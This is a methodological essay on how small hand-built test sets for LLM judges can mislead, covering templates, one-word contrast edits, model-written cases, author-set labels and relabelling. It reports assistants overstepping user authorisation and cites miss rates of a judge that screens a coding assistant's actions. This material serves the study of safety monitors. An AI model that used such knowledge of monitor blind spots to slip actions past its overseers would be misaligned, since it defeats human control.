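# Threats to validity in small hand-built evaluations of LLM judges

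## What a small judge study claims, and what else could explain its score

An LLM judge is a large language model that gives a verdict on an item under a stated criterion. The item may be an answer to a question, a summary, a message to a chatbot or an action that another program is about to take. Developers first used judges to score the output of other models. They later used judges to produce training data and feedback and to screen content for safety, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) recounts. Some judges give grades, and some pick the better of two answers. The simplest judges apply a written rule to accept or reject one proposal at a time, where a proposal is an action, plan, change or request. A proposal is violating if it breaks the rule and acceptable otherwise.

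This plain form is already in wide use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that checks a coding assistant's actions against written criteria and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic has since turned it on by default for four subscription plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Tests of such a judge are often small. Researchers write a few dozen proposals, decide which ones break the rule, and count how often the judge agrees. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) relies on test suites of 9 to 100 cases, most with fewer than 20. Home-made material is common in larger tests too. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 43.3% included items their creators had written by hand. 28.5% used only constructed tasks, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world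 tasks.

### Why researchers construct their cases

The main reason is that violations are rare. Anthropic could take 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions to test its judge, but it had only 52 real examples of the assistant overstepping what the user had authorised. For each of those, the assistant had to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody had to capture and label it. Anthropic also reports that users reject about 3% of individual permission requests. At that rate, a researcher would have to go through nearly 700 requests to find twenty rejected ones, and a rejected request doesn't necessarily break a rule.

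Privacy is the second obstacle. Anthropic could use its own staff's sessions, but an outside researcher does not have that source, and insurers and hospitals have records containing information they cannot share.

Constructed cases also let a researcher change one fact in a proposal and hold the rest fixed, which real records almost never permit. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, studied models that approve or deny refund and claim requests under written policies, with three similar past cases shown alongside. In one example, a customer asks for a refund on a computer game. The model approved the request in 0 of 6 tries when the past cases were recorded as denied and in 6 of 6 when they were recorded as approved, with the facts of the request and the past cases unchanged.

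Finally, whoever builds a case can build in its gold label, the verdict a researcher treats as correct when scoring the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, assembled 210 short science answers from stock sentences, so he knew which of ten required points each answer contained. More often, the people who wrote the case also decide its gold label by reading the rule, which makes it an author label.

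### The forty-case study

All the arithmetic uses an invented example. A company lets a software agent tidy its shared file store. The agent's one rule is that it may delete a file only if the person asking owns it or the owner has agreed in writing. An LLM judge screens each proposed deletion. To test the judge, the researchers write ten templates, which are sentor scenario patterns with details left open. In one template, a colleague might ask the agent to delete an old report and quote a message from its owner. The wording of that message determines whether the owner has agreed. The researchers make four cases from each template and label 20 of the 40 cases as violating and 20 as acceptable.

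The judge flags 19 of the 20 violating cases and wrongly flags 1 of the 20 acceptable ones.

| Gold label | Judge flags | Judge lets pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Acceptable | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The judge is right in 38 of 40 cases, and the researchers report an accuracy of 95%. Four other rates come out of the same table:

- Sensitivity is the share of violating proposals that the judge flags: 19/20, or 95%. Many papers call it recall, and what remains, here 5%, is the false-negative rate.
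- Specificity is the share of acceptable proposals that the judge lets pass: 19/20, or 95%. What remains is the false-positive rate.
- Precision is the share of flagged proposals that really are violating: 19/20, or 95%.
- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of violating proposals in the set: 20/40, or 50%. A set with this prevalence is balanced.

Three of these equal the accuracy only because the classes have the same size and the judge made one error in each, so every fraction comes out as 19/20. This makes it easy to mistake one rate for another, but in real data they can differ widely. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents that store information about their users, includes a check of an LLM judge on 855 pairs. For breaches of confidentiality, the judge flagged 61 of 62 violating items and 95 of 793 acceptable ones, which gives a sensitivity of 98%, a specificity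 of 88% and a precision of 39%, at a prevalence of 7%.

Overall accuracy can also hide that a judge makes one kind of error far more often than another. The judge Zhu tested erred on 4.72% of its verdicts, almost exactly the error rate of the forty-case study. But it accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Someone who cares about wrongful acceptances would want the 10.4% figure, which can't be worked out from overall accuracy.

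### Four claims

The table records forty verdicts. Whether they are sufficient evidence depends on what the researchers claim, so *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) judges an evaluation's validity separately for each claim, following a framework by Salaudeen and colleagues. A small judge study may make four claims, which need very different amounts of evidence.

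The most modest claim is that this judge sometimes passes a deletion that the rule forbids. The single missed case is enough to show this, provided it really is a violation.

A second claim is that one judge beats another. Suppose a rival judge gets 34 of the same forty cases right. The ranking may depend on which cases were chosen, even though both judges saw the same ones. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ran a panel of judges on four datasets and found that no judge won on all of them. Moving from the smallest to the largest model in one family raised accuracy from 0.463 to 0.678 on a set of adversarial comparisons but lowered it from 0.779 to 0.769 on a broader set.

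Third, the researchers may claim that the judge applies this written rule. This claim is about why the verdicts are right, and it implies that a verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the rule's answer unchanged and flip when an edit reverses it. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions with seven judges that decided whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Human annotators established which edits altered the correct verdict. When the judges were compared at a similar level of stability, their verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. A judge can therefore be very stable and still miss most of the edits that should change its verdict. Those edits were subtle, such as the removal of a hedge, and a deletion rule may well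 be easier to follow.

The most demanding claim is that the judge will work in deployment, on proposals that nobody wrote for a test. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a 2016 medical system that detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs with high sensitivity and specificity, measured against ophthalmologists' readings. Those results support a claim about detecting the disease in photographs, but relying on the system in a clinic requires evidence from the clinic.

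### Three rival explanations

A score of 95% is what a good judge would get. There are three standard ways to get it without one.

The cases may be easier than real ones, or they may follow their templates so closely that a surface cue such as wording, length or format predicts the label. A researcher can easily make the cases too simple by accident. On an earlier version of Zhu's bank of answers, judges' scores correlated with the gold scores at 0.99 to 1.00, which left no errors to study, so he had to build a harder bank. Anthropic's judge also did better on synthetic cases, missing 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of the 52 real oversteps. The two sets contain different kinds of violation, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to one set being synthetic, but the synthetic figure alone would have made the judge look better.

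The labels may record the authors' own reading of the rule. If the authors count "go ahead if you need the space" as agreement in writing, the judge scores a point for doing the same, even if the company's lawyers would read the rule differently.

The even split between violations and non-violations may make the judge look better than it would in practice. Where violations are rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections, and a score on a balanced set doesn't show this.

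These explanations do not threaten every claim equally.

| Claim | Easy or templated cases | Author labels | Half-and-half mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | Little damage | Fatal if the label on the missed case is wrong | None |
| One judge beats another | Both may score near the top, or one may gain more from the template | The winner may only share the authors' reading | Can hide a difference in the kind of error |
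| The judge applies the written rule | Fatal if wording alone predicts the labels | Reduces the claim to agreement with the authors | Little damage |
| The judge will work in deployment | Fatal until somebody compares the cases with real ones | Serious if users read the rule differently | Fatal for any statement about precision |

Small studies are worth doing because they can support the claim in the top row. A missed violation counts even if the case was easy, and an easy case makes the failure look worse. It also doesn't matter that violations make up half the set, since one miss is enough. The label could still be wrong, but researchers don't need one if they measure a change in verdicts instead of counting errors. Yao and colleagues showed that the recorded outcomes of past cases affected the decision on a request by comparing the approval rate under the two sets of records, which required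 no gold label for the request.

Their study shows that the failure is real, but an operator can't use it to estimate how many of next month's decisions will go wrong. The researchers wrote 310 requests and selected 65 on which one model wavered. When the past cases shown with a request were close copies of it, switching their recorded outcomes raised that model's approval rate by 41.7 percentage points. When the past cases were variants of a different request, the effect was 11.5 points on the selected requests and 4.0 points on 72 requests from outside the selection. The 4.0-point result narrowly missed the researchers' own criterion for success. The size of the effect depends heavily on which cases the researchers chose, and they say that naturally retrieved past cases in a stream of requests remain to be studied.

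The mix of cases can also make a comparison between judges misleading. Suppose judge A flags 19 of 20 violating cases and wrongly flags 3 of 20 acceptable ones, while judge B flags 17 and wrongly flags 1. They tie at 36 of 40 correct only because the set gives the two kinds of error equal weight. If these rates held in a stream of almost entirely acceptable proposals, judge B would raise about a third as many false alarms, though judge A would miss fewer violations.

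### Four kinds of validity

Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) set out four kinds of validity, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies to experiments with AI. Construct validity is how well a score measures the property it is supposed to measure, such as the application of a written rule. Internal validity is the degree to which an observed difference comes from the factor the researchers name, rather than something else that varied with it. External validity is how far a result holds for other cases, judges and settings. Statistical-conclusion validity is the degree to which the data are sufficient, and the analysis sound enough, to support the conclusion.

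Yang and colleagues sort the limitations of their judge study under these four headings. Under construct validity, they note that accuracy, agreement and bias probes do not cover everything reliability means. Under internal validity, they note that they compared a series of released models without controlling what changed between releases, and that logs from one experiment are missing. Under statistical validity, they cite unequal sample sizes and the limits of their significance tests. Under external validity, they cite the few model families, datasets and prompts they tried.

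In the forty-case study, author labels and surface cues mainly threaten construct validity. If the researchers edit one fact and attribute a changed verdict to that edit, any surface cue that changed with the fact also threatens internal validity. The cases' unrealistic ease and balanced mix limit external validity. None of these three rival explanations covers statistical-conclusion validity. Forty cases from ten templates might produce a 95% score by chance, and checking that requires a separate calculation. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

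### Trust without evidence of the property

Chehbouni and colleagues' main complaint is that people trust LLM judges mostly on two weak grounds. The first is face validity, meaning that the verdicts look plausible and the judge can explain each one fluently. The studies they cite tested these explanations for coherence or stability, but none tested whether the explanations reflected how the model had reached its verdict. The second ground is agreement with human raters, a form of convergent validity, meaning that two measures of the same property should correlate. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that this agreement is good evidence only if the human ratings are themselves valid, and they doubt that the ratings usually are. They cite a survey of twenty years of human evaluation in text generation, which found vague instructions and criteria that researchers defined inconsistently or not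 at all.

Many researchers use SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, to validate LLM judges. The original raters scored fluency on a five-point scale, looking at five summaries together. Three later papers tested judges against these ratings. One gave the judge the original definition of fluency with an irrelevant remark about "disfluency" added, one wrote its own definition, and one gave none. The scales also differed. The judges' scores may correlate highly with the human ratings, but it is hard to say what property both measured.

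*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* is a position paper and describes its literature review as not exhaustive. Fluency is also a much looser notion than ownership of a file, so human agreement ought to count for more when the rule is narrow and explicit. A weaker form of the argument still applies to narrow rules. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* states that agreement between two measures is evidence of validity only if somebody can explain why both should track the property in question. Public test sets often lack such an explanation. Chen and colleagues found that simple predictors that saw only surface form could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five of them, so a judge could match some of those labels without applying the criterion. In the forty-case study, the 95% is how often the judge agreed with the people who wrote the cases, and any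 explanation of why that agreement reflects the deletion rule has to come from how they wrote and labelled the cases.

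## Writing the cases: templates, controlled edits and model-generated text

The 95% result in the forty-case study depends on how the cases were written. A researcher can fill in a template, edit one detail of a finished case so that the correct verdict changes, or ask a language model to write the case. These methods are easy to combine, since a program can fill in the template and a model can make the edit. They differ in how much the researcher decides and in how easy it is to check that the text came out as intended.

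### Filling a template

A template for the deletion rule might read, "COLLEAGUE asks the agent to delete FILE, which Tom Weller owns, and quotes a message in which Tom writes MESSAGE." The words in capitals are slots. With eight colleagues, ten files and five messages, a short program generates 400 requests.

CheckList, a method and tool that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues presented in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), adapted the practice from software testing. One template combined lists of negations, positive verbs and things to like into sentences such as "I didn't love the food." A commercial sentiment classifier got 76.4% of these wrong. Classifiers from that time are now outdated, but lists are still useful because a model may handle some forms of negation and fail on others, and a few hand-picked sentences can miss that.

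The two predictions about edits that Chen and colleagues tested on judges also come from CheckList, where they are called invariance tests and directional tests. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND Corporation tool that runs both kinds of test on LLM judges. The tool either rewrites an answer so that the correct label flips, or changes only the spacing, wording or length.

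With a template, the researcher knows exactly what differs between two cases, but the cases leave out any situation the researcher didn't think of. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that filling a template's slots still depends on the author's creativity, and that cases written from scratch often have low coverage. The 400 requests all describe one situation, so they provide far less information than 400 unrelated requests would.

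Filling slots can also change the correct verdict by accident. Suppose Tom is on the list of colleagues as well. He would then be asking to delete his own file in 50 of the 400 requests, which the rule allows whatever the message says.

### Editing one detail

The second method starts from a finished case. Here is an acceptable proposal in full:

> Leila Haddad asks the agent to delete travel-costs-2023.xlsx from the shared finance folder. Tom Weller owns the file. Leila pastes in a message that Tom sent her on Tuesday: "I've finished with the 2023 travel costs. You're welcome to delete the file." The agent proposes to delete travel-costs-2023.xlsx.

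And here is its violating twin:

> Leila Haddad asks the agent to delete travel-costs-2023.xlsx from the shared finance folder. Tom Weller owns the file. Leila pastes in a message that Tom sent her on Tuesday: "I've finished with the 2023 travel costs. You're welcome to copy the file." The agent proposes to delete travel-costs-2023.xlsx.

The two proposals differ by one word. Tom has agreed to copying but has said nothing about deletion, so the rule forbids the second proposal. Two more edits complete the study's four cases from this template.

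| Case | Change to the base proposal | Gold label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Acceptable |
| 2 | Tom's message permits copying | Violating |
| 3 | Ruth Osei owns the file, and the message still comes from Tom | Violating |
| 4 | "You're welcome to" becomes "Feel free to" | Acceptable |

A judge that only checks for a friendly permission will pass case 3, because its message is identical to the one in case 1. Case 2 is riskier for the researchers, because if "copy" appears in every violating case and in no acceptable one, a judge could identify the violations from that word alone.

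The idea of the twin goes back to contrast sets, which Gardner, Basmova and colleagues proposed for the language models of the time in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). They took test items from ten datasets and made small changes by hand that usually reversed the gold label. In one item, an astronaut's career followed a normal progression "once she was picked" by NASA, and they changed "once" to "before", which reversed the order of events. Models did worse on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25%.

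The edits have to be small so that the edited case keeps the quirks of the original's wording. If both twins mention a finance folder, a judge can't use the folder to tell them apart. Gardner and colleagues also scored models on consistency, which means getting every member of a set right. A judge that accepts everything would be right on half of the forty cases but consistent on none of the ten templates.

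They add two warnings that also apply to judges. Contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't confirm that a model has understood the task, because nobody can write every near neighbour of a case. Whoever writes the edits should not look at a model's outputs while writing, or the set will drift towards that model's weaknesses.

A small edit does not guarantee that the correct verdict changes. Chen and colleagues gave three human readers 288 edits meant to make a scientific claim stronger or broader, and the readers' majority label matched the intention for 246 of them. For one type of edit, which restated a single observation as a standing property, it matched in only 26 of 45 cases. The readers mostly agreed with each other about these cases, and they often agreed that the edit had changed nothing.

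### Asking a language model to write the case

A language model can write requests in many voices and add details that no template contains, but the researcher controls the text only through the prompt.

For *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) built 2,400 altered answers to test judges, mostly by asking GPT-4 Turbo to insert a particular kind of error. Sometimes the model described the error correctly but failed to put it in the answer, so the researchers checked all the inserted errors by hand.

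Later models have not removed the need for review. Reviewers on the RAND project accepted the model's rewrites unchanged for three fairly simple benchmarks. The fourth benchmark consisted of long records of an agent at work, and reviewers had to change 14 of the 16 records that the model was supposed to turn into violations, but only 2 of the 16 that it was supposed to improve. Dev and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the safety training of GPT-4o, the model that did the rewriting. A model that avoids writing bad behaviour spoils the violating cases but not the acceptable ones, so a judge may tell them apart by flaws in the rewriting rather than by the violations.

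Rewording the prompt may not fix a model's faulty edits. Chen and colleagues wanted edits that lengthened a sentence without changing its claim, but the generating model padded with phrases like "as is well known", which add a claim of their own. Three revisions of the prompt failed to stop this. Using a program to check for a fixed list of forbidden phrases worked much better. Readers judged that the claim had changed in 67.4% of 46 padded sentences before the filter and 10.9% of 46 afterwards.

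Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, distinguish three ways a machine-made case can fail: the planned edit may not suit the criterion, the model may not carry it out, or the edit may not have the expected effect in that particular text. A change of formatting, for example, doesn't affect whether a summary is faithful but may affect whether it is professional. They compared their own system with the RAND tool, using the same recent model to generate cases for both. When the planned edit suited the criterion, the model carried it out in 71% of their system's cases and 86% of the RAND tool's. Edits that were carried out almost always had the expected effect. Of all potential cases, including those with unsuitable plans, 57% and 61% respectively were usable. These percentages are based on three GPT-5.2 verdicts per question, with no human check, so any systematic errors in that model's judgments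 would affect them all.

### A 32-point gap that was not there

A fault in generated text can go unnoticed despite a great deal of careful analysis. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes such a case in a Turkish and English corpus for measuring judges' biases, with data from July 2026. For each Turkish item, a model read a short encyclopedia passage and wrote one answer faithful to it and one that contradicted it. Three judges then chose between the two. The English pairs came from HaluEval, a public benchmark.

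The judge GLM reached a selection accuracy of about 0.64 on 500 Turkish items that DeepSeek had written, against 0.96 in English. Two other judges did better on the same Turkish items, with Gemini scoring 0.99 and DeepSeek itself 0.85. GLM appeared to be simply weak in Turkish.

The gap first appeared on 50 items, where GLM scored 0.54. It remained on 500 items, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.68.

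Ballı then proposed an explanation based on training data and answer length. GLM split Turkish words into fewer pieces than the other judges did, which ruled out excessive splitting as a cause, but its developers' reports suggested that it had been trained on little text outside Chinese and English. DeepSeek's Turkish answers also averaged about two words, compared with about forty-five for Gemini's. Ballı reasoned that such short answers would hurt the weakest judge's performance most, and the order of the scores was consistent with this.

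The last check was a controlled experiment in which Gemini wrote the items and everything else was supposed to stay the same. GLM scored 1.00 on Gemini's items and 0.61 on 200 items written by DeepSeek. This looked like a real interaction between the writing model and the judging model, and Ballı made it the central result.

Ballı then read the raw text and found that none of DeepSeek's items contained a proper wrong answer. In 81.0% of them, the text given as the wrong answer was the beginning of a pleasantry, such as the Turkish for "of course", cut off in the middle of the next word. In 12.2% it repeated the right answer exactly, and in the remaining 6.8% it was some other fragment.

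The cause was a five-token limit shared by the code that called the judges and the code that called DeepSeek to write answers. A token is a word or part of one, so five are enough for a judge to reply "A" or "B". Gemini wrote its answers through separate code without that limit.

Ballı set a separate 300-token limit for generation and told the model to leave out introductory phrases. The mean length of DeepSeek's wrong answers rose from 2.1 to 20.0 words, and 98.8% of these answers were now valid. GLM scored 1.00 on 80 of the new items.

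A larger sample couldn't help, because it drew more items from the same faulty source. The experiment's failure is more instructive, because it changed the writing model and the length limit together, so no one could tell which of them mattered. In Shadish, Cook and Campbell's terms, this was a failure of internal validity.

The fault also distorted a real preference. When DeepSeek judged Turkish answers of one or two words, it chose a version with a bullet point over the identical plain text 43% of the time, compared with 81% for answers of sixteen words or more. A researcher who tested only the short answers would have reported a mild preference for plain text.

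Ballı concludes that statistics about judges' verdicts can't reveal a fault in the items. This seems right, but Ballı also had a statistic about the items themselves, their average length of two words, and fitted it into the explanation. That length may not have looked absurd because the prompt had asked for a short answer, but anyone who reads "Of course, ver" can see at once that something has gone wrong.

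### What a program can check and what somebody must read

In software testing, an oracle is a way of telling whether a program's output is correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input the "test oracle problem". Ballı applies the idea to the test cases. If a program makes the violating twin by replacing "delete" with "copy" in Tom's message, anyone can repeat the replacement and compare the result with the stored text. A wrong answer that a model writes freely has no such fixed relation to the right answer. If it is very short, somebody has to read it to find out whether it is broken or just short.

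To demonstrate the difference, Ballı took 50 Turkish sentences containing numbers and had a program change the first number in each. The program deliberately skipped sentences at random, 20 in all. Comparing each sentence with its original caught all 20 unchanged sentences and passed the other 30, without calling a model.

The comparison was almost certain to catch skipped edits, since a skipped edit leaves two identical strings. It shows that the check takes little effort, but not how many other kinds of fault a similar check would catch. The two methods also differ less than Ballı suggests. The same comparison would have caught the 12.2% of generated items in which the wrong answer repeated the right one, though it would have missed the other faulty items.

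A string comparison also doesn't show that an edit has changed the correct verdict, and 42 of Chen and colleagues' 288 edits failed on this point. An edit that passes may still be unrealistic. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tests judges with edits that a program makes to good answers, such as dropping the last sentences, shuffling the order or changing the numbers, a method KC compares to CheckList and contrast sets. The edits are deliberately crude so that the altered answer is sure to be worse, and KC acknowledges that they leave out subtler errors. The edits that are easiest to check may therefore also be the easiest for a judge to spot. Ballı claims only that the faults of mechanical edits are easier to find, not that such edits produce better cases.

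For generated text, Ballı advises reading 15 to 20 raw items in full before computing any statistic. This applies to each condition, meaning each combination of writing model, language and prompt. The number comes from a short calculation. If a share *p* of the items is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 99% chance of meeting at least one faulty item, a reader needs

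*n* ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − *p*).

That is 7 items if half are faulty, 13 at 30%, 21 at 20% and 44 at 10%. Reading twenty items will reveal a fault that affects a third of the set, but if the fault affects only 5%, a reader still has a 36% chance of missing it. The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises a faulty item on sight. Ballı would add the mean length for each condition and the share of broken items, and would repair or exclude any condition where that share reaches 10%.

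This evidence comes from one author's pipeline and one wrong setting. It shows that such a fault can survive the usual checks, but not how often this happens. Ballı also acknowledges not reading the English benchmark items in the same way, although their correct answers average only 2.2 words.

Raw verdicts are also worth reading, because the program that parses them can make mistakes. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a first run in which the judge seemed to have marked 190 answers correct, 10 retracted and none incorrect. The researchers knew this was impossible because they had read some of the transcripts. Their program had searched each verdict for the string "CORRECT", so it also counted "INCORRECT" verdicts as correct.

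### The order of work

For the forty-case study, the steps run as follows.

1. The researchers note which part of the deletion rule each of the ten templates tests, and which facts would make a proposal acceptable.
2. They write one acceptable proposal per template in full, with real-looking names, files and messages instead of slots.
3. They make the other three cases by small edits, two of which reverse the verdict. They store each edit as a pair of old and new words.
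4. A program repeats every edit and compares the result with the stored text. It also looks for duplicate cases and for an owner who turns up as the person asking.
5. If a model has written any of the text, they keep its raw output, give generation its own length limit and compare word counts between violating and acceptable cases.
6. Somebody reads all forty cases with the rule at hand, since a set this small needs no sampling. The reader checks that each case makes sense and that each edit does to the verdict what the researchers intended.
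7. They repair or drop faulty cases, record how many there were and fix the set before the judge sees any of it.
8. After the run, they read the judge's raw replies next to the verdicts that the program extracted from them, and only then count the errors.

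## Who sets the labels, and what agreement with them shows

In the forty-case study, the researchers set all the gold labels themselves. They also wrote the cases and the prompt that explains the rule to the judge. In many small projects, the same people also write the rule.

### How agreement becomes circular

Suppose one template describes a chat in which Leila asks Tom whether she may delete his file, and Tom replies with a thumbs-up. The researcher who writes the case regards a thumbs-up as written agreement, so she labels the case acceptable. She also writes the judge's prompt, where she explains that any reply in a chat or an email counts as written agreement. The judge lets the request pass and scores a point.

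If she had held the opposite view, she would have changed both the label and the prompt, and the judge would have flagged the request and scored the same point. The point therefore shows that the judge recovered her intention from the prompt, not whether a thumbs-up satisfies the rule. Developers need a judge that interprets their prompts as intended, but this is a narrower finding than "the judge applies the deletion rule". It is narrower still if she revises the prompt after every miss until the judge agrees with her.

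Shared instructions can produce agreement by themselves. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), three judges scored the answers of 32 models to 100 tasks, and a common rubric structure was enough to restore 62% of their total agreement. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tried to improve rubrics by having a model rewrite the clauses on which five judges differed most. On SummEval, the judges' agreement with each other rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with human raters did not increase. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement rose enough to meet the preregistered criteria. Both studies concern the quality of open-ended text, which leaves more room for interpretation than a rule about file ownership.

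Having another language model set the labels doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues used human annotators because, with a model's labels, their test would have measured agreement between two models. If both models missed the same changes, the judge would have appeared to detect them.

Authors often label the items themselves. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) validated a judge on 664 items labelled by two of its authors. The judge agreed with them on 89.3% of the items. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.76. A second author can catch the first one's slips, but two people who designed a rubric together may read it the same way.

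### When authors may set the labels

Researchers running a small judge study can set the labels themselves if they claim only that the judge applies a stated rule, provided that the rule as written determines the labels. Anyone can then check the labels against the rule, just as anyone can check a teacher's answer key to an arithmetic test by redoing the sums.

For some of the forty cases, it makes no difference who set the label. In one, Ruth owns the file and only Tom has agreed to its deletion, and a stranger applying the rule would reach the same label as the researchers. The thumbs-up case is different because the rule doesn't define what counts as writing, so the label depends on an unstated decision about whether a thumbs-up qualifies.

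Yao and colleagues went furthest in keeping personal judgment out of the labels, using a program to compute them for 24 cases. Each answer followed from one step of arithmetic or counting, such as counting days across the end of a month to check a 14-day limit. They kept every case well clear of the limit and left out rules that call for discretion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each case six times without seeing any past cases and was right 79.9% of the time. A case can therefore be hard for a model even when its label is indisputable, and errors on such cases can't be blamed on subjective labeling.

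Researchers can test their own labels by writing a one-line reason for each, using only the words of the rule and the facts of the case. "Ruth owns the file and has not agreed" passes this test, but "Tom's thumbs-up is a form of writing" fails because it adds a premise. Researchers can then either add that premise to the rule, where the judge and everyone else can read it, or treat the case as having more than one defensible label.

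The defence is limited because even a perfect score on stipulated labels doesn't show whether the company's staff want the rule applied that way.

### Labels that follow the building plan

Authors can also get a label wrong when the rule is clear, because they rely on their memory of how they built the case instead of reading the finished text. Suppose that in one template Tom writes, "You're welcome to delete the file. It can go." The researchers replace "delete" with "copy" and label the new case a violation. But most readers would still take "It can go" as permission to delete the file. A program that checks the edit would miss the error, because the word was replaced as planned.

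This kind of error is widespread in public test sets. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, four of which researchers use to test judges and reward models (models trained to score answers). They collected the responses of 114 models to 20,986 items. Item response theory comes from educational testing. It uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate how able each test-taker is and how each question behaves. In the version they used, the chance that a model matches an item's gold label is

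*c* + (*d* − *c*) · σ(*a*(θ − *b*)).

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as its argument grows. The floor *c* allows for lucky guesses, and the ceiling *d* is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the label.

On a sound item, strong models nearly always match the label, so the ceiling on the match rate is close to 1. If the label is wrong, stronger models tend to disagree with it more often. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item twice, with the ceiling at 1 and then at 0, and ranked the items by how much better the second fit explained the responses. Of the 200 top-ranked items, 95% had wrong labels. The method flagged 874 items, and 81% of them were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items.

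GPT-5.4 assigned the labels behind these percentages after reading arguments from models on both sides of each dispute. Land and Bikel reviewed the most suspicious items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld a gold label when the item had no single best answer. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models left the ranking almost unchanged, but a bias shared by all the models would still go undetected. The method can also wrongly flag an item when strong models choose the same plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore treat a high rank as a reason to review an item, not as a new label.

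They trace the errors to three sources. The most common is a mechanical construction rule. RM-Bench, for example, pairs a good answer with a worse one containing a planted error and rewrites both in several styles, so a terse version of the good answer may be compared with a detailed version of the bad one. For a prompt that asks for a program to find the common elements of two arrays, the answer labelled as better is a single sentence restating the task, with no code, while the answer labelled as worse contains a working Python program. The label follows the construction rule because the sentence is a rewrite of the good answer, but a judge that agrees with the label has picked the useless response. The method flagged 32% of RM-Bench's hard chat items.

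Other label errors are copied from older collections. In one arithmetic problem, two neighbours each eat four apples a day for 30 days, and the copied gold answer is 150 instead of 240. The remaining errors come from items with no single best answer, such as multiple-choice questions where two options mean the same thing.

Forty cases and a few models are not enough for this kind of fit. A simpler substitute is to give several strong models the rule and the cases, then reread every case where most of them reject the label. The substitute is weaker. When Land and Bikel cut their panel to seven models, precision among the top 100 items fell from 98% to 71%, and counting the models that disagreed with the label did about as well, at 75%. Researchers can use the substitute to find labels to recheck, but somebody still has to decide what each label should be.

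### Relabelling by people who did not write the cases

Independent relabelling starts before the judge has run. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) sets out a strict plan for it. The researchers drew the sample and fixed the instructions and labelling sheet before calling any judge. The annotator may not be an author or use a model. The researchers may describe the judge's score as checked against a human only if kappa reaches 0.60. Otherwise, they will report the annotator's rates next to the judge's. They had not yet collected the labels, so the plan offers a procedure to follow but no evidence about the outcome.

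The researchers then need annotators who had no part in writing the cases. Chen and colleagues had three paid annotators, all competent in the field, label each item. They trained the annotators on shared items, which the researchers later discarded. For the deletion rule, people who manage shared files at another company would be suitable, because they know the work but haven't heard the researchers discuss the cases.

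Annotators should get the same written rule as the judge, word for word, and no spoken explanation. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark of research integrity, three people labelled a sample of responses using the judges' rubric. If an annotator asks, for example, what counts as writing, the researchers should note the question before answering, since it points to a gap in the rule.

The labelling sheet should hide the author label, the judge's verdict and which cases share a template, and it should keep the four cases from each template apart. An annotator who sees two proposals that differ by one word will guess that somebody changed the word on purpose, and may choose a label based on the guessed purpose rather than on what the proposal says.

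Each annotator works alone and chooses "violating", "acceptable" or "insufficient information". Yao and colleagues also offered the third option. Without it, an annotator who can't tell has to guess, and about half of those guesses will match the author label and look like confirmation.

The researchers calculate agreement from the annotators' first labels, before anybody discusses them. Discussion can bring out a fact that one annotator missed, but it can also favor the most confident annotator's view, and the resulting consensus hides how much the annotators differed. In the *SciIntBench* check, the three annotators were unanimous on 88.3% of 997 responses, and the researchers used a majority vote only for the final label.

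Agreement between annotators also helps interpret the judge's score. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators labelled 90 responses, with two annotators per response. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, and the kappa between the humans was within 0.05 of that. A judge that agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other may have little room to improve on that rubric, but the same 86.7% would be a poor result if the humans had agreed on everything.

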